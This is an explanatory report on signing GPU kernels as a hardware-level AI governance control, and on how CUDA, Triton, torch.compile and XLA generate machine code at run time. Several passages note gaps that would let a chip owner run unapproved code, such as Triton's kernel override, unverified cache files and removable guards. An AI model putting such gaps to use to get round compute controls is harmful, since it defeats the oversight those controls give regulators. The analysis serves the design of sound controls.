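# Signing GPU Kernels When Machine-Learning Software Compiles Them at Run Time

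## Why anyone would want AI chips to run only signed code

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. AI developers train and run their models on large numbers of GPUs and similar chips. The small programs that run on these chips are called kernels (unrelated to an operating system's kernel). Some proposals for governing AI would build controls into the chips themselves. One such control would allow a chip to run only kernels that an approved party has signed, meaning that the party has attached cryptographic proof that it approved that exact file. But machine-learning software writes and compiles many of its kernels while a job is running, so there is often no file to sign at the time of approval.

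### From source code to a running kernel

Matrix multiplication makes up much of the work in a language model, and a typical kernel divides it into tiles. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated matrix multiplications from models such as Llama-3-70B with a tile of 128 × 128 × 32, which runs at close to the best speed on a range of hardware. If a program multiplies two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices with that tile, the result is split into 1,024 blocks of 128 × 128 numbers. For each block, the GPU loads a 128 × 32 piece of the first matrix and a 32 × 128 piece of the second, multiplies them, and adds the product to a running total. It repeats this step 128 times per block, and different parts of the chip work on different blocks at the same time.

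An ordinary computer, called the host, starts this work. It runs the main program and the driver, the software through which programs control the GPU. The driver places the kernel's instructions and the two matrices in the GPU's memory, then queues a launch command that gives their locations and the number of blocks to compute.

The driver loads machine code, the instructions that one model of GPU executes. NVIDIA stores these in a file called a cubin. Programmers almost always write human-readable source code instead, and a compiler translates it, usually first into an intermediate representation such as NVIDIA's PTX and then into machine code. Ahead-of-time compilation happens before the program is deployed or started, and just-in-time compilation happens while the program that needs the kernel is running. An advantage of waiting is that the exact size of the matrices may be available by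 then, so the compiler can write a specific number of columns, such as 4,096, into the machine code.

### Signed firmware, unsigned kernels

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. To create a digital signature, the signer computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key that nobody else holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the signer approved those exact bytes.

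NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs make this check every time they start. A GPU contains several small management processors that run firmware, the low-level code that sets up and controls the device. On the Hopper and Blackwell generations, a unit called the Foundation Security Processor starts first, from code fixed permanently in the chip. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends this processor the address of the next piece of firmware along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The processor starts that firmware only if the signature is valid, and the firmware then authenticates the next piece. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) calls this arrangement Secure Boot and adds that the hardware prevents any change to the firmware until the next reset.

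AMD similarly says in its brochure for the Instinct MI355X, a chip in its MI350 series, that Secure Boot helps ensure that "only trusted firmware runs". In 2026 it also listed secure boot among the features of the MI400 series.

Ordinary kernels face no comparable test. Nertney and Mandakolathur state that users' existing kernels should work without changes even when the GPU is in its confidential computing mode, which adds encryption and isolation. A kernel written by a user can run on the same terms as one from NVIDIA's library. The evidence for AMD is thinner because it comes from short product descriptions. They present Secure Boot as protection for firmware, and they advertise open compilers and runtimes, which users need to build and load their own kernels.

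Confidential computing is not an exception, though it can look like one. It relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) defines as a hardware-enforced isolation boundary. The machine's operator cannot read or alter what runs inside. TEEs also provide attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it has loaded so that a remote user can check it before trusting the machine with secrets.

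*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that in this mode the system encrypts and authenticates all commands, kernels and data passing between host and GPU, without requiring changes to users' programs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how this works on NVIDIA's H100. The driver and the GPU agree on secret session keys at start-up. The driver then encrypts or signs what it sends, and engines on the GPU verify it on arrival. A successful check shows that the message came unaltered from the user's protected virtual machine, but not that any outside party approved the kernel, because the user's own machine holds the keys and can send any kernel.

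Attestation leaves the same gap. The attestation report that Gu and colleagues examined has 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, and NVIDIA describes GPU attestation as proof that the hardware is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware. In the start-up sequence that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe, user programs may run only after attestation succeeds. The report therefore covers the platform but not the kernels, which arrive afterwards.

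AI chips already have a mechanism for rejecting unsigned code, which their makers apply to firmware. Kernel signing would extend the same kind of admission check to the programs that do the AI work. The chip would run only the programs that pass.

### What governments might gain

One argument for putting controls in hardware is that a chip is a physical object that somebody can withhold, whereas people can copy data and algorithms and share them around the world (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). A handful of companies dominate the chip supply chain. High-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them would not affect most computing.

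The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but regulators have little means of enforcing such rules at the hardware level. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) observes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them.

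One much-discussed remedy is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. A basic licence controls whether the chip runs and for how long, but not what it computes. Requiring signed code would give the approving body some control over that as well. It could, for example, sign only software that counts its own operations, or refuse to sign software built for a prohibited kind of training. This control is limited even in principle, because training a model and answering questions with it both depend on matrix multiplication, so a signature on a single multiplication kernel reveals little about the purpose of the job. The approving body would have to consider which kernels run together, and in what order.

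Advocates of chip-level controls sometimes cite Apple. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone's block on unauthorised applications as evidence that hardware mechanisms of this general type already work in commercial products. A forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, suggests that NVIDIA's chips should reject unsigned software as Apple's do, but offers no engineering to support this. The two cases also differ, because an iPhone developer submits a finished application for approval, while a machine-learning researcher often has no finished kernels to submit.

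### Two hardware designs that come close

The most developed general scheme is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the overall idea, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works through the engineering. The scheme is meant to let a company or a state prove something about its use of AI chips, such as the total computation behind a model, without revealing the model.

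The design adds two parts to an AI chip. A guarantee processor, small and simple enough for outsiders to audit, sits between the chip and the outside world and can monitor the data and instructions going in and out. A secure enclosure surrounds the chip and the processor to guard against physical interference. The enclosure needs to make tampering evident to a later inspector if the purpose is only to verify what an owner has done, but stopping forbidden uses in advance requires tampering to trigger a response, such as wiping the secret keys or blowing microscopic fuses that permanently disable the chip.

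The guarantee processor follows a set of rules, which could be controlled by anyone from the chip's owner alone to a group of states. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept new rules only if a minimum number of parties sign them, such as three out of five governments. The processor could also require a firmware update every few months and block the chip if none arrived.

Signatures are central to flexHEGs, but they cover the rules and the guarantee processor's own firmware. Petrie and Aarne treat kernels mainly as evidence. The guarantee processor could monitor or log the kernels that the host sends and use them to draw conclusions about the job. The basic design does not require each kernel to be signed, although the guarantee processor would be well placed to check kernel signatures.

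FlexHEGs are still at an early stage. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect the first ones to compromise on security. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that uses power measurements. A year later, Ansari still placed the full architecture among the mechanisms that need research and development. Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the parts directly into their chips, the new chips would displace the old ones at the frontier of AI 3.7 to 7.9 years after work started.

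Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a narrower device. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would sit throughout the chip, each controlling some essential piece of logic such as addition or the routing of data. The licensing cycle runs as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out to an authorising body.
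3. The authorising body signs a licence that is valid for that number only, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. The block checks the licence against a public key wired into its circuitry and, if the signature is valid, raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops the logic it controls.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. The design uses many blocks so that an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits around them.

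As designed, the licence limits only the quantity of computation. In one sentence about future work, Petrie suggests that later licences might "permit computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads". This is the closest the technical literature on off-switches comes to signed kernels. Petrie does not explain how a block would recognise an approved workload. A block that controls an adder handles the numbers to be added, which look much the same whichever program supplied them. Some other part of the chip would have to identify the kernel and pass the result to the blocks in a form an attacker could not forge.

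No published proposal appears to work out kernel signing for AI chips in detail. Ansari surveyed the literature from 2022 to 2026 and sorted it into 20 hardware mechanisms, and kernel signing is not among them. The closest mechanism would have several parties approve a training run before it starts. Ansari rates that idea speculative and reports that no prototype exists. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists the related research question of how to ensure that given code and model weights run only with a licence that the chip verifies. The stated goal is to restrict AI software to approved chips, whereas kernel signing would restrict chips to approved software.

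### Why a signature needs a finished file

Firmware suits signing because it changes rarely and the manufacturer has the complete file before any customer does. The signature is valid only for those exact bytes. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by one byte, begins 185f8db3. The hashes look unrelated, so a signature on one word is not valid for the other.

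The same is true of the matrix multiplication kernel. If the compiler uses tiles of 128 by 64 instead of 128 by 128, or fixes the number of columns at 8,192 instead of 4,096, the machine code changes and the old signature is no longer valid. The new kernel may be just as harmless as the old one, but a signature check can't show that.

An approver could try to sign every version of a kernel in advance, but would need to know them all beforehand. Alternatively, the machine that compiles the kernel could sign it on the spot, but then the private key has to be available on a machine that the chip's owner controls. Unless something protects the key from the owner, the owner can approve anything. Signing at run time can be difficult even when the owner isn't trying to cheat. Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* describes a tool that companies can use to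 protect their own deployments by signing kernels written in Triton, a popular language for GPU kernels. Its developers could not sign kernels during just-in-time compilation, because moving the compiled files means rewriting an index that lists their locations, which invalidates the index's signature.

The problem has four broad answers, and most of the tools for them come from ordinary software security rather than AI governance. An approver can sign finished machine code and have the chip reject everything else, which rules out compiling at run time. An approver can instead sign an intermediate representation and trust a particular compiler to translate it into machine code. A build system can supply evidence that approved tools built a binary from approved source code. Or the admission check can test what a kernel does, regardless of where it came from.

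## How the GPU driver and Triton produce machine code at run time

On NVIDIA GPUs, two kinds of software commonly produce machine code on the host after a job has started. The driver can translate a kernel from an intermediate representation when loading it. Compilers for languages such as Triton run inside the user's program and normally give the driver a finished cubin.

### How the driver finds or makes machine code

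Many users of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programming, write kernels in C++. According to NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing*, the company's compiler, nvcc, separates the GPU code from the host code, translates the GPU code into PTX, and runs a tool called ptxas to turn the PTX into a cubin. PTX is an instruction set for an imaginary processor. No chip executes it directly, but ptxas can translate it for many real chips.

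A cubin runs on only a few GPU models. Every NVIDIA GPU has a version number called its compute capability. A cubin runs only on GPUs with the same major number as the version it was compiled for and an equal or higher minor number. For example, a cubin compiled for version 8.6 runs on an 8.9 GPU, but not on an 8.0 GPU or on the H100, which is version 9.0.

Developers often pack several translations of the same kernels into an application, in a container called a fatbin. One of NVIDIA's examples holds cubins for versions 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6, along with PTX for version 7.0. On an 8.9 GPU, the driver loads the 8.6 cubin. On an H100, none of the cubins will run, so the driver compiles the PTX into machine code for version 9.0. PTX works on any GPU of its own version or later, but not on earlier ones.

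NVIDIA designed the system this way so that old programs would run on new chips. NVIDIA points out that an application built for Turing GPUs in 2018 can run on a Blackwell GPU from 2025, although nobody could have made a Blackwell cubin in 2018. Without PTX, every new generation would break any application whose developer did not recompile it. Each new driver can also include a better compiler, which improves existing applications, according to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*.

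The user has to wait for this compilation. NVIDIA's *CUDA Pro Tip*, an older post, describes a test of an application that used a large library of kernels. The library had cubins for versions 1.0, 1.3 and 2.0, but the GPU was version 3.5, so the driver had to compile every kernel from PTX, which took about 75 seconds.

The driver normally saves the machine code it compiles in a folder called the compute cache, so that the next run can skip compilation. In that test, the kernels did not fit in the cache, which then held 32 MiB by default, so the 75-second delay recurred every time the application started. NVIDIA's *CUDA Environment Variables* now lists a default of 1 GiB on desktops and servers. When the cache is full, the driver deletes older entries.

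The driver also discards the cache's contents when the user upgrades the driver, because the new compiler may produce better machine code. The same application may then run different machine code on the same GPU, even if its developer has changed nothing. A signature on the earlier machine code would not be valid for the new code.

The driver does not have to compile every kernel when a program starts. By default, CUDA loads a kernel only when the program first calls it, which reduces start-up time and memory use. A kernel that a job first calls in its final hour might not be compiled to machine code until then.

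From compute capability 10.0 onwards, NVIDIA's driver can adapt even a finished cubin built for one GPU to another compatible GPU in the same family. NVIDIA calls this step off-target finalization. For example, if an application contains a cubin for version 10.0 and runs on a 10.3 GPU, the driver adjusts the code to suit the 10.3 GPU. By default, it adapts each kernel when the program launches it. This is much quicker than compiling PTX, and the driver skips it if the cubin already matches the GPU exactly.

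When the driver adapts the cubin, a signature on the original file could pass a check on the host but not match the instructions that reach the GPU. A check on the GPU would examine the adapted instructions, which the approver never signed.

### Programs that compile for themselves

Users can control the driver's compiler with two environment variables, which are values set before a program starts. When CUDA_FORCE_PTX_JIT is set to 1, the driver ignores an application's cubins and compiles its PTX. Developers use this to confirm that the application contains working PTX and so will run on future GPUs. Setting CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT makes the driver use only the cubins, so a kernel without a compatible cubin fails to load.

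NVIDIA offers that second behaviour as a way to test whether an application is complete. It can't reliably prevent run-time compilation, because whoever starts the program can leave the variable unset. It also applies only to PTX inside an application, so a program can still compile a kernel by other means and give the driver the resulting cubin.

NVIDIA's NVRTC library translates CUDA C++ into PTX while a program is running. The program can write a kernel's source code as text, perhaps inserting numbers it has just calculated, and pass the text to NVRTC. It can then load the PTX through the driver or use another NVIDIA library, the PTX Compiler API, to produce machine code itself.

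NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* demonstrates the second route with a small program that adds two vectors, or lists of numbers. The program holds the PTX as text in memory and uses the library to compile it for an 8.0 GPU. It then reserves enough memory for the result, copies the machine code there and has the driver load it from that address. The program never writes the kernel to disk, so a tool that checked only files would miss it.

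Developers use the library partly because it lets a program compile code early and load it later, whereas the driver does both in one step. The library can accept newer versions of PTX than an old driver supports. It also lets a program keep its own cache, which is useful because programs can't control how the driver caches compiled code.

One PTX file can produce many cubins, because the library's compilation options can change the machine code. The program must name a target GPU. It can also set the optimization level or limit the number of registers, the small, very fast storage slots that hold the numbers a GPU thread is working on. A higher limit generally makes each thread faster, but fewer threads can run at once because they all share the same pool of registers. Another option controls whether the compiler may combine a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which can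 slightly change the rounding of the answer.

### Tile IR, a newer input to the driver

In December 2025, NVIDIA released CUDA 13.1, which gave the driver another form of program to compile, CUDA Tile IR. Unlike PTX, which describes what each thread does, Tile IR describes operations on whole tiles of data, such as the blocks in a matrix multiplication, and the compiler decides how to divide the work among threads. The last step of compilation therefore involves more decisions than it does for PTX.

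NVIDIA's *CUDA Tile IR* gives an example kernel that prints 128 numbers. A developer converts the kernel to bytecode, a compact binary form of Tile IR. A tool called tileiras can compile the bytecode ahead of time into a cubin for a particular GPU. The developer can also load the bytecode directly, and the driver compiles it automatically. The host program for the two methods differs only in the name of the file it loads.

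An admission check would have to distinguish between cubin and bytecode files, even though the program loads both with the same command. A signature can cover the machine code in a cubin, but bytecode has not yet been compiled to machine code.

NVIDIA also offers cuTile, for writing tile kernels in Python. NVIDIA's *Compilation and Export* explains that cuTile normally compiles a kernel when the program launches it, to suit the data at hand. Developers can instead export a kernel in advance, as a cubin or as bytecode. From version 13.3, exported bytecode need not name a target GPU. An approver who signed intermediate representations could then sign one file for several kinds of GPU, but would separately have to consider how stable such formats are over time.

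### A vector addition in Triton

Developers write Triton kernels as Python functions, and one that adds two vectors can be as short as this:

```python
@triton.jit
def add(a, b, out, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    ok = i < n
    total = tl.load(a + i, mask=ok) + tl.load(b + i, mask=ok)
    tl.store(out + i, total, mask=ok)
```

The first line marks the function for just-in-time compilation. The GPU runs many copies of the kernel, and each copy handles one block of the vectors. The variable `i` holds the positions in that block, and `ok` marks those that fall within the vectors' length, `n`. The kernel loads the numbers at those positions, adds them and stores the sums.

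A post on the blog of PyTorch, a widely used framework for building and training AI models, traces a similar kernel on an NVIDIA V100, which has compute capability 7.0. The vectors have 98,432 numbers and each block handles up to 1,024, so the job needs 97 blocks, the last of which has only 128 numbers left to add.

Triton first parses the Python function and converts it to Triton IR, which does not yet depend on the type of GPU but already depends on the call. The IR records that the vectors contain 32-bit floating-point numbers, that a block has 1,024 of them, and that the length and the memory addresses of the three vectors are multiples of 16. The length itself is still an input that the host supplies at each launch, so its value, 98,432, does not appear in the code.

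The compiler next translates the code into Triton GPU IR, fitting the work to the hardware. It sets the target to compute capability 7.0 and assigns four warps to each block. A warp is a group of threads that execute together, and on this GPU it has 32 threads. Each thread takes four neighbouring numbers, so the 128 threads cover 512 numbers at a time and need two rounds to finish a block. For a matrix multiplication, the compiler would also arrange the data at this stage to suit the GPU's specialised matrix circuits.

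The compiler then translates the kernel into the intermediate representation of LLVM, an open-source compiler project that many programming languages share. Operations on whole blocks have now become operations on single numbers. The code fetches four 32-bit numbers from memory in one step, then extracts and adds them individually. Fetching these 16 bytes at once requires a suitably aligned address, which is one reason Triton checked whether the addresses were multiples of 16.

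That stage outputs PTX, in which the addition appears as the instruction `add.f32`. The last step converts the PTX into a cubin for the V100 and sets details such as which physical registers hold each number. AMD GPUs use AMD's own assembly language in place of PTX and a binary format called hsaco in place of the cubin.

In this standard route, the driver receives a cubin and has no PTX to compile, so setting CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT would not prevent Triton from creating new kernels. A cubin that Triton has just compiled reaches the driver in the same form as one that a developer compiled in advance.

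### What makes Triton compile another version

The compiled vector addition works only for calls that match the facts recorded in it. For any other call to the kernel, Triton compiles another version. *Towards Feature Complete Triton Support in JAX-Triton* (Rechinskii and Khan, 2026) describes how this process, called specialization, works. The first time a program uses a kernel, Triton reads the kernel's list of inputs and generates a small function to handle them. At every launch, that function checks the inputs' types and values and determines which version the call needs.

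Suppose a program has already compiled the vector addition for 32-bit numbers, a length of 98,432 and blocks of 1,024. The table shows the effects of some changes to the next call.

| Change to the call | New version? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Length becomes 98,448 | No | The length is still a multiple of 16, and the host supplies it at launch |
| Length becomes 98,433 | Yes | The length is no longer a multiple of 16 |
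| Length becomes 1 | Yes | Triton treats the value 1 as a special case and writes it into the code |
| The vectors hold 16-bit numbers | Yes | The code depends on the data type |
| Block size becomes 512 | Yes | The kernel declares the block size as a compile-time constant |
| One vector starts one number later in memory | Yes | Its address is no longer a multiple of 16 |
| Each block uses eight warps | Yes | The number of warps is a compilation option |

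Even this simple kernel can have up to 24 versions for a single data type, block size, set of options and type of GPU. Each of the three addresses either is or is not a multiple of 16, which gives eight combinations. The length can be 1, a multiple of 16 or some other number, which triples the total. Most programs would need only a few of these versions, but an approver who wanted to sign the kernel for general use would have to consider them all.

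The special cases exist to make kernels faster. In many arrays, neighbouring numbers sit side by side in memory, so the distance between them, called the stride, is 1. If the compiler knows the stride is 1, it can load several numbers together. If a program leaves out an optional input, the compiler can remove the code that would have used it.

Programmers can ask Triton to specialize a kernel further. In an example from Rechinskii and Khan, a program that passes a stride of 4 as an ordinary number gets a general version that reads the stride at run time, but if the program marks the stride as a constant, Triton compiles a version with 4 written into the code. A program can also pass one function to another as an input, and Triton normally copies that function's body into the kernel. The machine code then depends on a function that may not appear in the kernel's own source code, so an approver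 would have to review both the kernel and the function.

Triton has two options that can reduce the number of versions. One turns off specialization for chosen inputs, and the other turns off only the alignment checks. Applying the first option to the length in the vector addition would reduce the 24 versions to eight, but the compiler would have less information and might produce slower code.

Signing the versions would also not ensure that a program uses the right one. NVIDIA warns of this problem in cuTile, which makes similar assumptions. If a developer exports a kernel using an example array whose address happens to be a multiple of 16, the exported kernel may rely on this always being true. If it is then run on an array at an address that is not a multiple of 16, its behaviour is undefined, meaning that NVIDIA does not guarantee any particular result. Just-in-time compilation avoids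 the problem because the compiler checks the actual inputs. A signing scheme would need to record each version's assumptions and have trusted software check them at launch.

### Triton's cache and its key

Compiling a kernel takes time, so Triton saves the result on disk. By default, it saves the output of every stage, from Triton IR to the cubin, along with a small file describing the compilation settings. Red Hat's *Understanding Triton Cache* (2025) reports that start-up was about 30% faster when the cache already held the kernels.

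To find a kernel again, Triton calculates a key. It joins five pieces of information and applies SHA-256 to the result:

```
key = SHA-256(compiler - source - backend - options - environment)
```

The compiler part contains Triton's version number and hashes of the compiler's files. The source part covers the kernel's name and code, the other functions it calls, the types of its inputs, its constants, and facts such as whether an address is a multiple of 16. The backend part identifies the type of GPU. The options include the number of warps, and the environment part lists certain environment variables that can affect compilation.

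If any of these changes, the key changes too, and Triton compiles the kernel again. After an upgrade, Triton therefore ignores every kernel that the old version saved, including any whose machine code would be the same.

When a program needs a version of a kernel that it has not yet loaded, Triton takes these steps:

1. It calculates the key and converts it into the name of a folder, by default inside `~/.triton/cache`.
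2. It looks in that folder for the results of an earlier compilation, unless the developer has set TRITON_ALWAYS_COMPILE to 1.
3. If the results are there, it loads the saved machine code and runs the kernel.
4. If not, it compiles the kernel stage by stage, saves the results and then runs it.

Developers can intervene in the fourth step by setting TRITON_KERNEL_OVERRIDE to 1. Triton then checks at each stage for a replacement file and uses it instead of its own output. Developers following Triton's instructions run the kernel once and save a copy of every stage, edit the one they want to change, delete the others and run the kernel again. Red Hat's flowchart places this check before Triton calculates the key, but that seems to be a simplification, because the replacement files sit in a folder named after the kernel's hash and Triton's instructions also include forcing a new compilation.

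This is useful for debugging or hand-tuning a kernel. It also means the machine code may not match the Python source. A developer could replace `add.f32` with `mul.f32` in the PTX of the vector addition, and the kernel would multiply instead. The Python function would still describe an addition, and the key would not change.

### Why the key is not a signature

The key is a SHA-256 hash of the inputs to a compilation, including the source code and the compiler itself, so anyone with the same inputs can calculate it. It identifies a compilation request but does not prove that the file in the folder is the result of that request. An approver therefore cannot use the key in place of a signature on the finished kernel, which has to cover the compiler's output.

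Each folder in Triton's cache has an index listing the saved files. The source code shows that Triton reads the index, confirms that a file exists at each location and returns the locations to the rest of the program, without hashing the files' contents. If someone replaced the cubin for the vector addition with a different working cubin that had the same file name and kernel name, Triton would load it under the old key.

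The same applies when several machines share a cache over a network, which Triton also supports. Triton sends the key to the server, then saves and uses whatever data the server returns for it. A company that shares kernels this way has to trust everyone who can write to the server.

Triton also compiles some host code at run time and caches it in a similar way. The cache key is a hash of the code's source and platform details, and Triton loads whatever file it finds under that key. A signing scheme that covered only GPU kernels would leave this host code unsigned.

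The lack of a check on cached files is not a defect in a tool meant to save time. On a personal machine, anyone who can change a user's cache can probably also change the user's Python programs, so checking the cached files would add little protection. Governance is different because whoever controls the cache may be the chip's owner, whom the signatures are supposed to constrain. Red Hat's tool for signed caches cannot change the loading step itself, so it adds the missing check when Triton reads its lists of files.

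### Where an approver could find the final machine code

The standard version of Triton stores a cubin in its cache after compilation, so an approver could at least find one to sign. The approver could also run the same compiler on another machine to produce a cubin for each version of the kernel that a customer expected to need. A job that needed any other version would have to stop or wait for approval.

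NVIDIA's *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes an experimental version of Triton that produces Tile IR instead of PTX. When a developer sets ENABLE_TILE to 1, Triton's cache contains `.tileIR` files instead of the usual cubins. These files are still an intermediate representation, which the driver can compile when it loads them, so an approver who searched the cache would not find finished machine code.

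The project is still at an early stage. At its launch it required a Blackwell GPU, and developers had to build it from source. It did not support every Triton operation, and it was slow when a kernel calculated a separate memory address for each number, as the vector addition does. NVIDIA plans to let developers choose between PTX and Tile IR for each kernel, so a single job might use both.

An approver who insisted on signing machine code would therefore have to compile the Tile IR with tileiras beforehand and require customers to load the resulting cubins. The approver would also need a separate cubin for each exact GPU model, because on recent chips the driver might otherwise adapt a signed cubin while loading it.

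## How torch.compile, XLA and autotuning multiply the kernels

A programmer wrote the vector addition by hand, so its source code existed before any job used it. In many machine-learning jobs, software generates the Triton code instead. PyTorch users can pass a model to a function called `torch.compile`, which generates source code for new kernels while the job is running and sends it to Triton. An approver could not review even the source code of these kernels in advance.

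### From a PyTorch model to new Triton code

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, carrying out each operation as soon as Python reaches it. It mostly uses kernels that PyTorch's developers or the chip maker compiled earlier, and such kernels suit signing well. But eager mode is often slow because each kernel writes its result to the GPU's main memory and the next kernel must read it back. `torch.compile` examines many operations together so it can combine them.

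The two main parts of torch.compile are TorchDynamo, which works out which operations a program performs, and TorchInductor, which generates kernels for them. According to PyTorch's *TorchDynamo Deep Dive*, TorchDynamo intercepts a Python function just before it runs and reads its bytecode, the simple instructions Python translates a program into. It extracts the PyTorch operations as a graph, which records each operation and where its inputs come from.

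*Inside torch.compile Guards* (Jain, 2025) follows a small model through this process. The model takes an array with 4 rows of 8 numbers. It applies layer normalization, which rescales each row to a standard average and spread, then adds `a` and `b` to the result. The program has set `a` to 2 and `b` to 5, so TorchDynamo's graph has three operations: normalize, add 2, and add 5. The graph contains 2 and 5 as constants, along with `eps`, a layer setting (here 0.00001) that prevents division by zero.

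The graph gives correct answers only while those facts hold, so TorchDynamo also creates a list of checks called guards. In this example they include checks that the array still has four rows of eight 32-bit numbers, that `a` is still 2 and `b` is still 5, and that `eps` has not changed. The host evaluates the guards before every later call and reuses the compiled code if they all pass. If one fails, it tries any other versions it has compiled for that function, and if none fits, it compiles a new one.

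TorchInductor turns the graph into code. Jain ran the model on a CPU, but on a GPU TorchInductor would write Triton source, probably a single kernel that loads each row, normalizes it, adds the two numbers and stores the result. Combining operations like this is called fusion. PyTorch's libraries have a kernel for layer normalization, but there is no reason to include one that also adds 2 and 5.

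Jain then changes the model's input from 4 rows to 8, as a researcher would by doubling the batch size, the number of examples that a model processes at once. The guard on the array's size fails, so PyTorch compiles again. Changing `eps` from 0.00001 to 0.01 has the same effect. If the researcher edited the model to set negative results to zero, TorchDynamo would record a fourth operation and TorchInductor would write a kernel that includes it. In each case the GPU would receive a kernel that did not exist when the job was approved.

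Code that does no mathematics can also affect the kernels. PyTorch's *Dynamo Core Concepts* (2025) describes a function that squares an array and halves it, saves the result to disk, then cubes it and divides by six. TorchDynamo cannot include the save in a graph, so it creates one graph for the arithmetic before the save and another for the arithmetic after. Without the save, there would be one graph, and TorchInductor could fuse all the arithmetic into one kernel. A researcher who adds a line to inspect an intermediate result may therefore change which kernels run.

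### How dynamic shapes help

To avoid compiling a new version for every array size, PyTorch can treat a size as an input that the host supplies at each launch. By default, it compiles the first version for the exact sizes it sees. If a later call has a different size, it tries to compile a more general version. In Jain's example, the change from 4 rows to 8 would produce a second version that could also handle 16 or 32 rows. A programmer who knows that the number of rows will vary can mark it as dynamic beforehand and avoid compiling the first, narrower version.

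PyTorch also limits recompilation, normally to eight times per function. After that, it uses eager mode for calls that fit no existing version. Users can raise the limit, and one version of a function may contain many kernels.

Dynamic shapes would shorten an approver's list of kernels, but they do not help when a researcher changes a data type or edits a layer. The best kernel still depends on the input size. In tests with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, PyTorch's developers left the batch size dynamic but told the compiler which size to expect, so that it would choose a kernel that was fast at that size. Two users who expected different batch sizes could therefore end up with different kernels.

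As with cuTile's exported kernels, a valid signature would not ensure that a program uses the right version. That depends on the guards, which run on the host. PyTorch lets users remove some of these guards to save time, through options it labels unsafe.

### XLA, JAX and TPUs

XLA is a compiler that several frameworks use, including JAX, Google's Python framework for machine learning. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* explains it with a function that multiplies two matrices, multiplies the result by 0.125 and reverses its sign. Compilation on a GPU has four main steps:

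1. JAX converts the function into StableHLO, a set of about 100 operations, each with fixed array sizes. In the example, the matrices are 1,024 × 512 and 512 × 2,048.
2. XLA rewrites the graph to make it faster. It chooses how to arrange the arrays in memory and groups operations into fusions. Here the matrix multiplication, the scaling and the change of sign become one fusion.
3. For each remaining operation, XLA either calls a ready-made kernel from an NVIDIA library or generates a new one. A fusion always becomes exactly one kernel.
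4. XLA generates simpler kernels through LLVM and uses Triton for fusions that include matrix multiplication. Both routes produce PTX, which NVIDIA's compiler turns into machine code.

If the function multiplied by 0.25 instead of 0.125, the fused kernel would contain a different constant. The array sizes are also part of the program, so a new batch size normally requires a new compilation.

XLA also autotunes kernels by timing several versions of each on the chip and keeping the fastest. It can save the results for later jobs. OpenXLA's *Persisted autotuning (GPU only)* describes a cache with one file for each distinct fusion. The files record the best settings, and XLA still runs the other compilation steps, so an approver who signed the files would not be signing finished kernels. JAX has a separate cache for complete compiled programs.

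XLA's autotuning cache is off by default, and users must keep results from different versions of XLA separate themselves. Even with saved results, XLA may have to tune some kernels again when a researcher changes the model, moves to another type of GPU or installs a version of XLA that forms different fusions.

This makes it harder for an approver to compile a customer's program elsewhere. XLA can compile for a GPU that is not present from a description of it, but OpenXLA's *XLA Tooling* says the user must then turn off autotuning or load its results from an earlier run.

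On a GPU, the host launches many separate kernels, but for Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, XLA compiles the graph into one program that includes the fusions. An approver would have fewer, larger files to sign, but changing one layer would invalidate the signature on the whole program, whereas on a GPU the unchanged kernels would keep their signatures. The host still normally compiles the TPU program when the job runs. Google has also tuned TPU programs by varying their data layouts, fusions and tile sizes, so the choice of settings can change the TPU file too.

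### How autotuning chooses a kernel

The best tile size for a matrix multiplication depends on the matrices and the chip, and compilers cannot always predict it. TorchInductor has a mode called max-autotune that tests the options. PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor’s CuteDSL backend* describes how this works for a matrix multiplication:

1. TorchInductor checks which sources of kernels, such as Triton and NVIDIA's cuBLAS library, can handle the sizes and data types involved.
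2. It generates a set of candidates from templates, varying settings such as the tile size and the number of warps.
3. It compiles the candidates, runs each one on the GPU and measures how long it takes.
4. It keeps the fastest and saves both the compiled kernel and a record of which candidate won.

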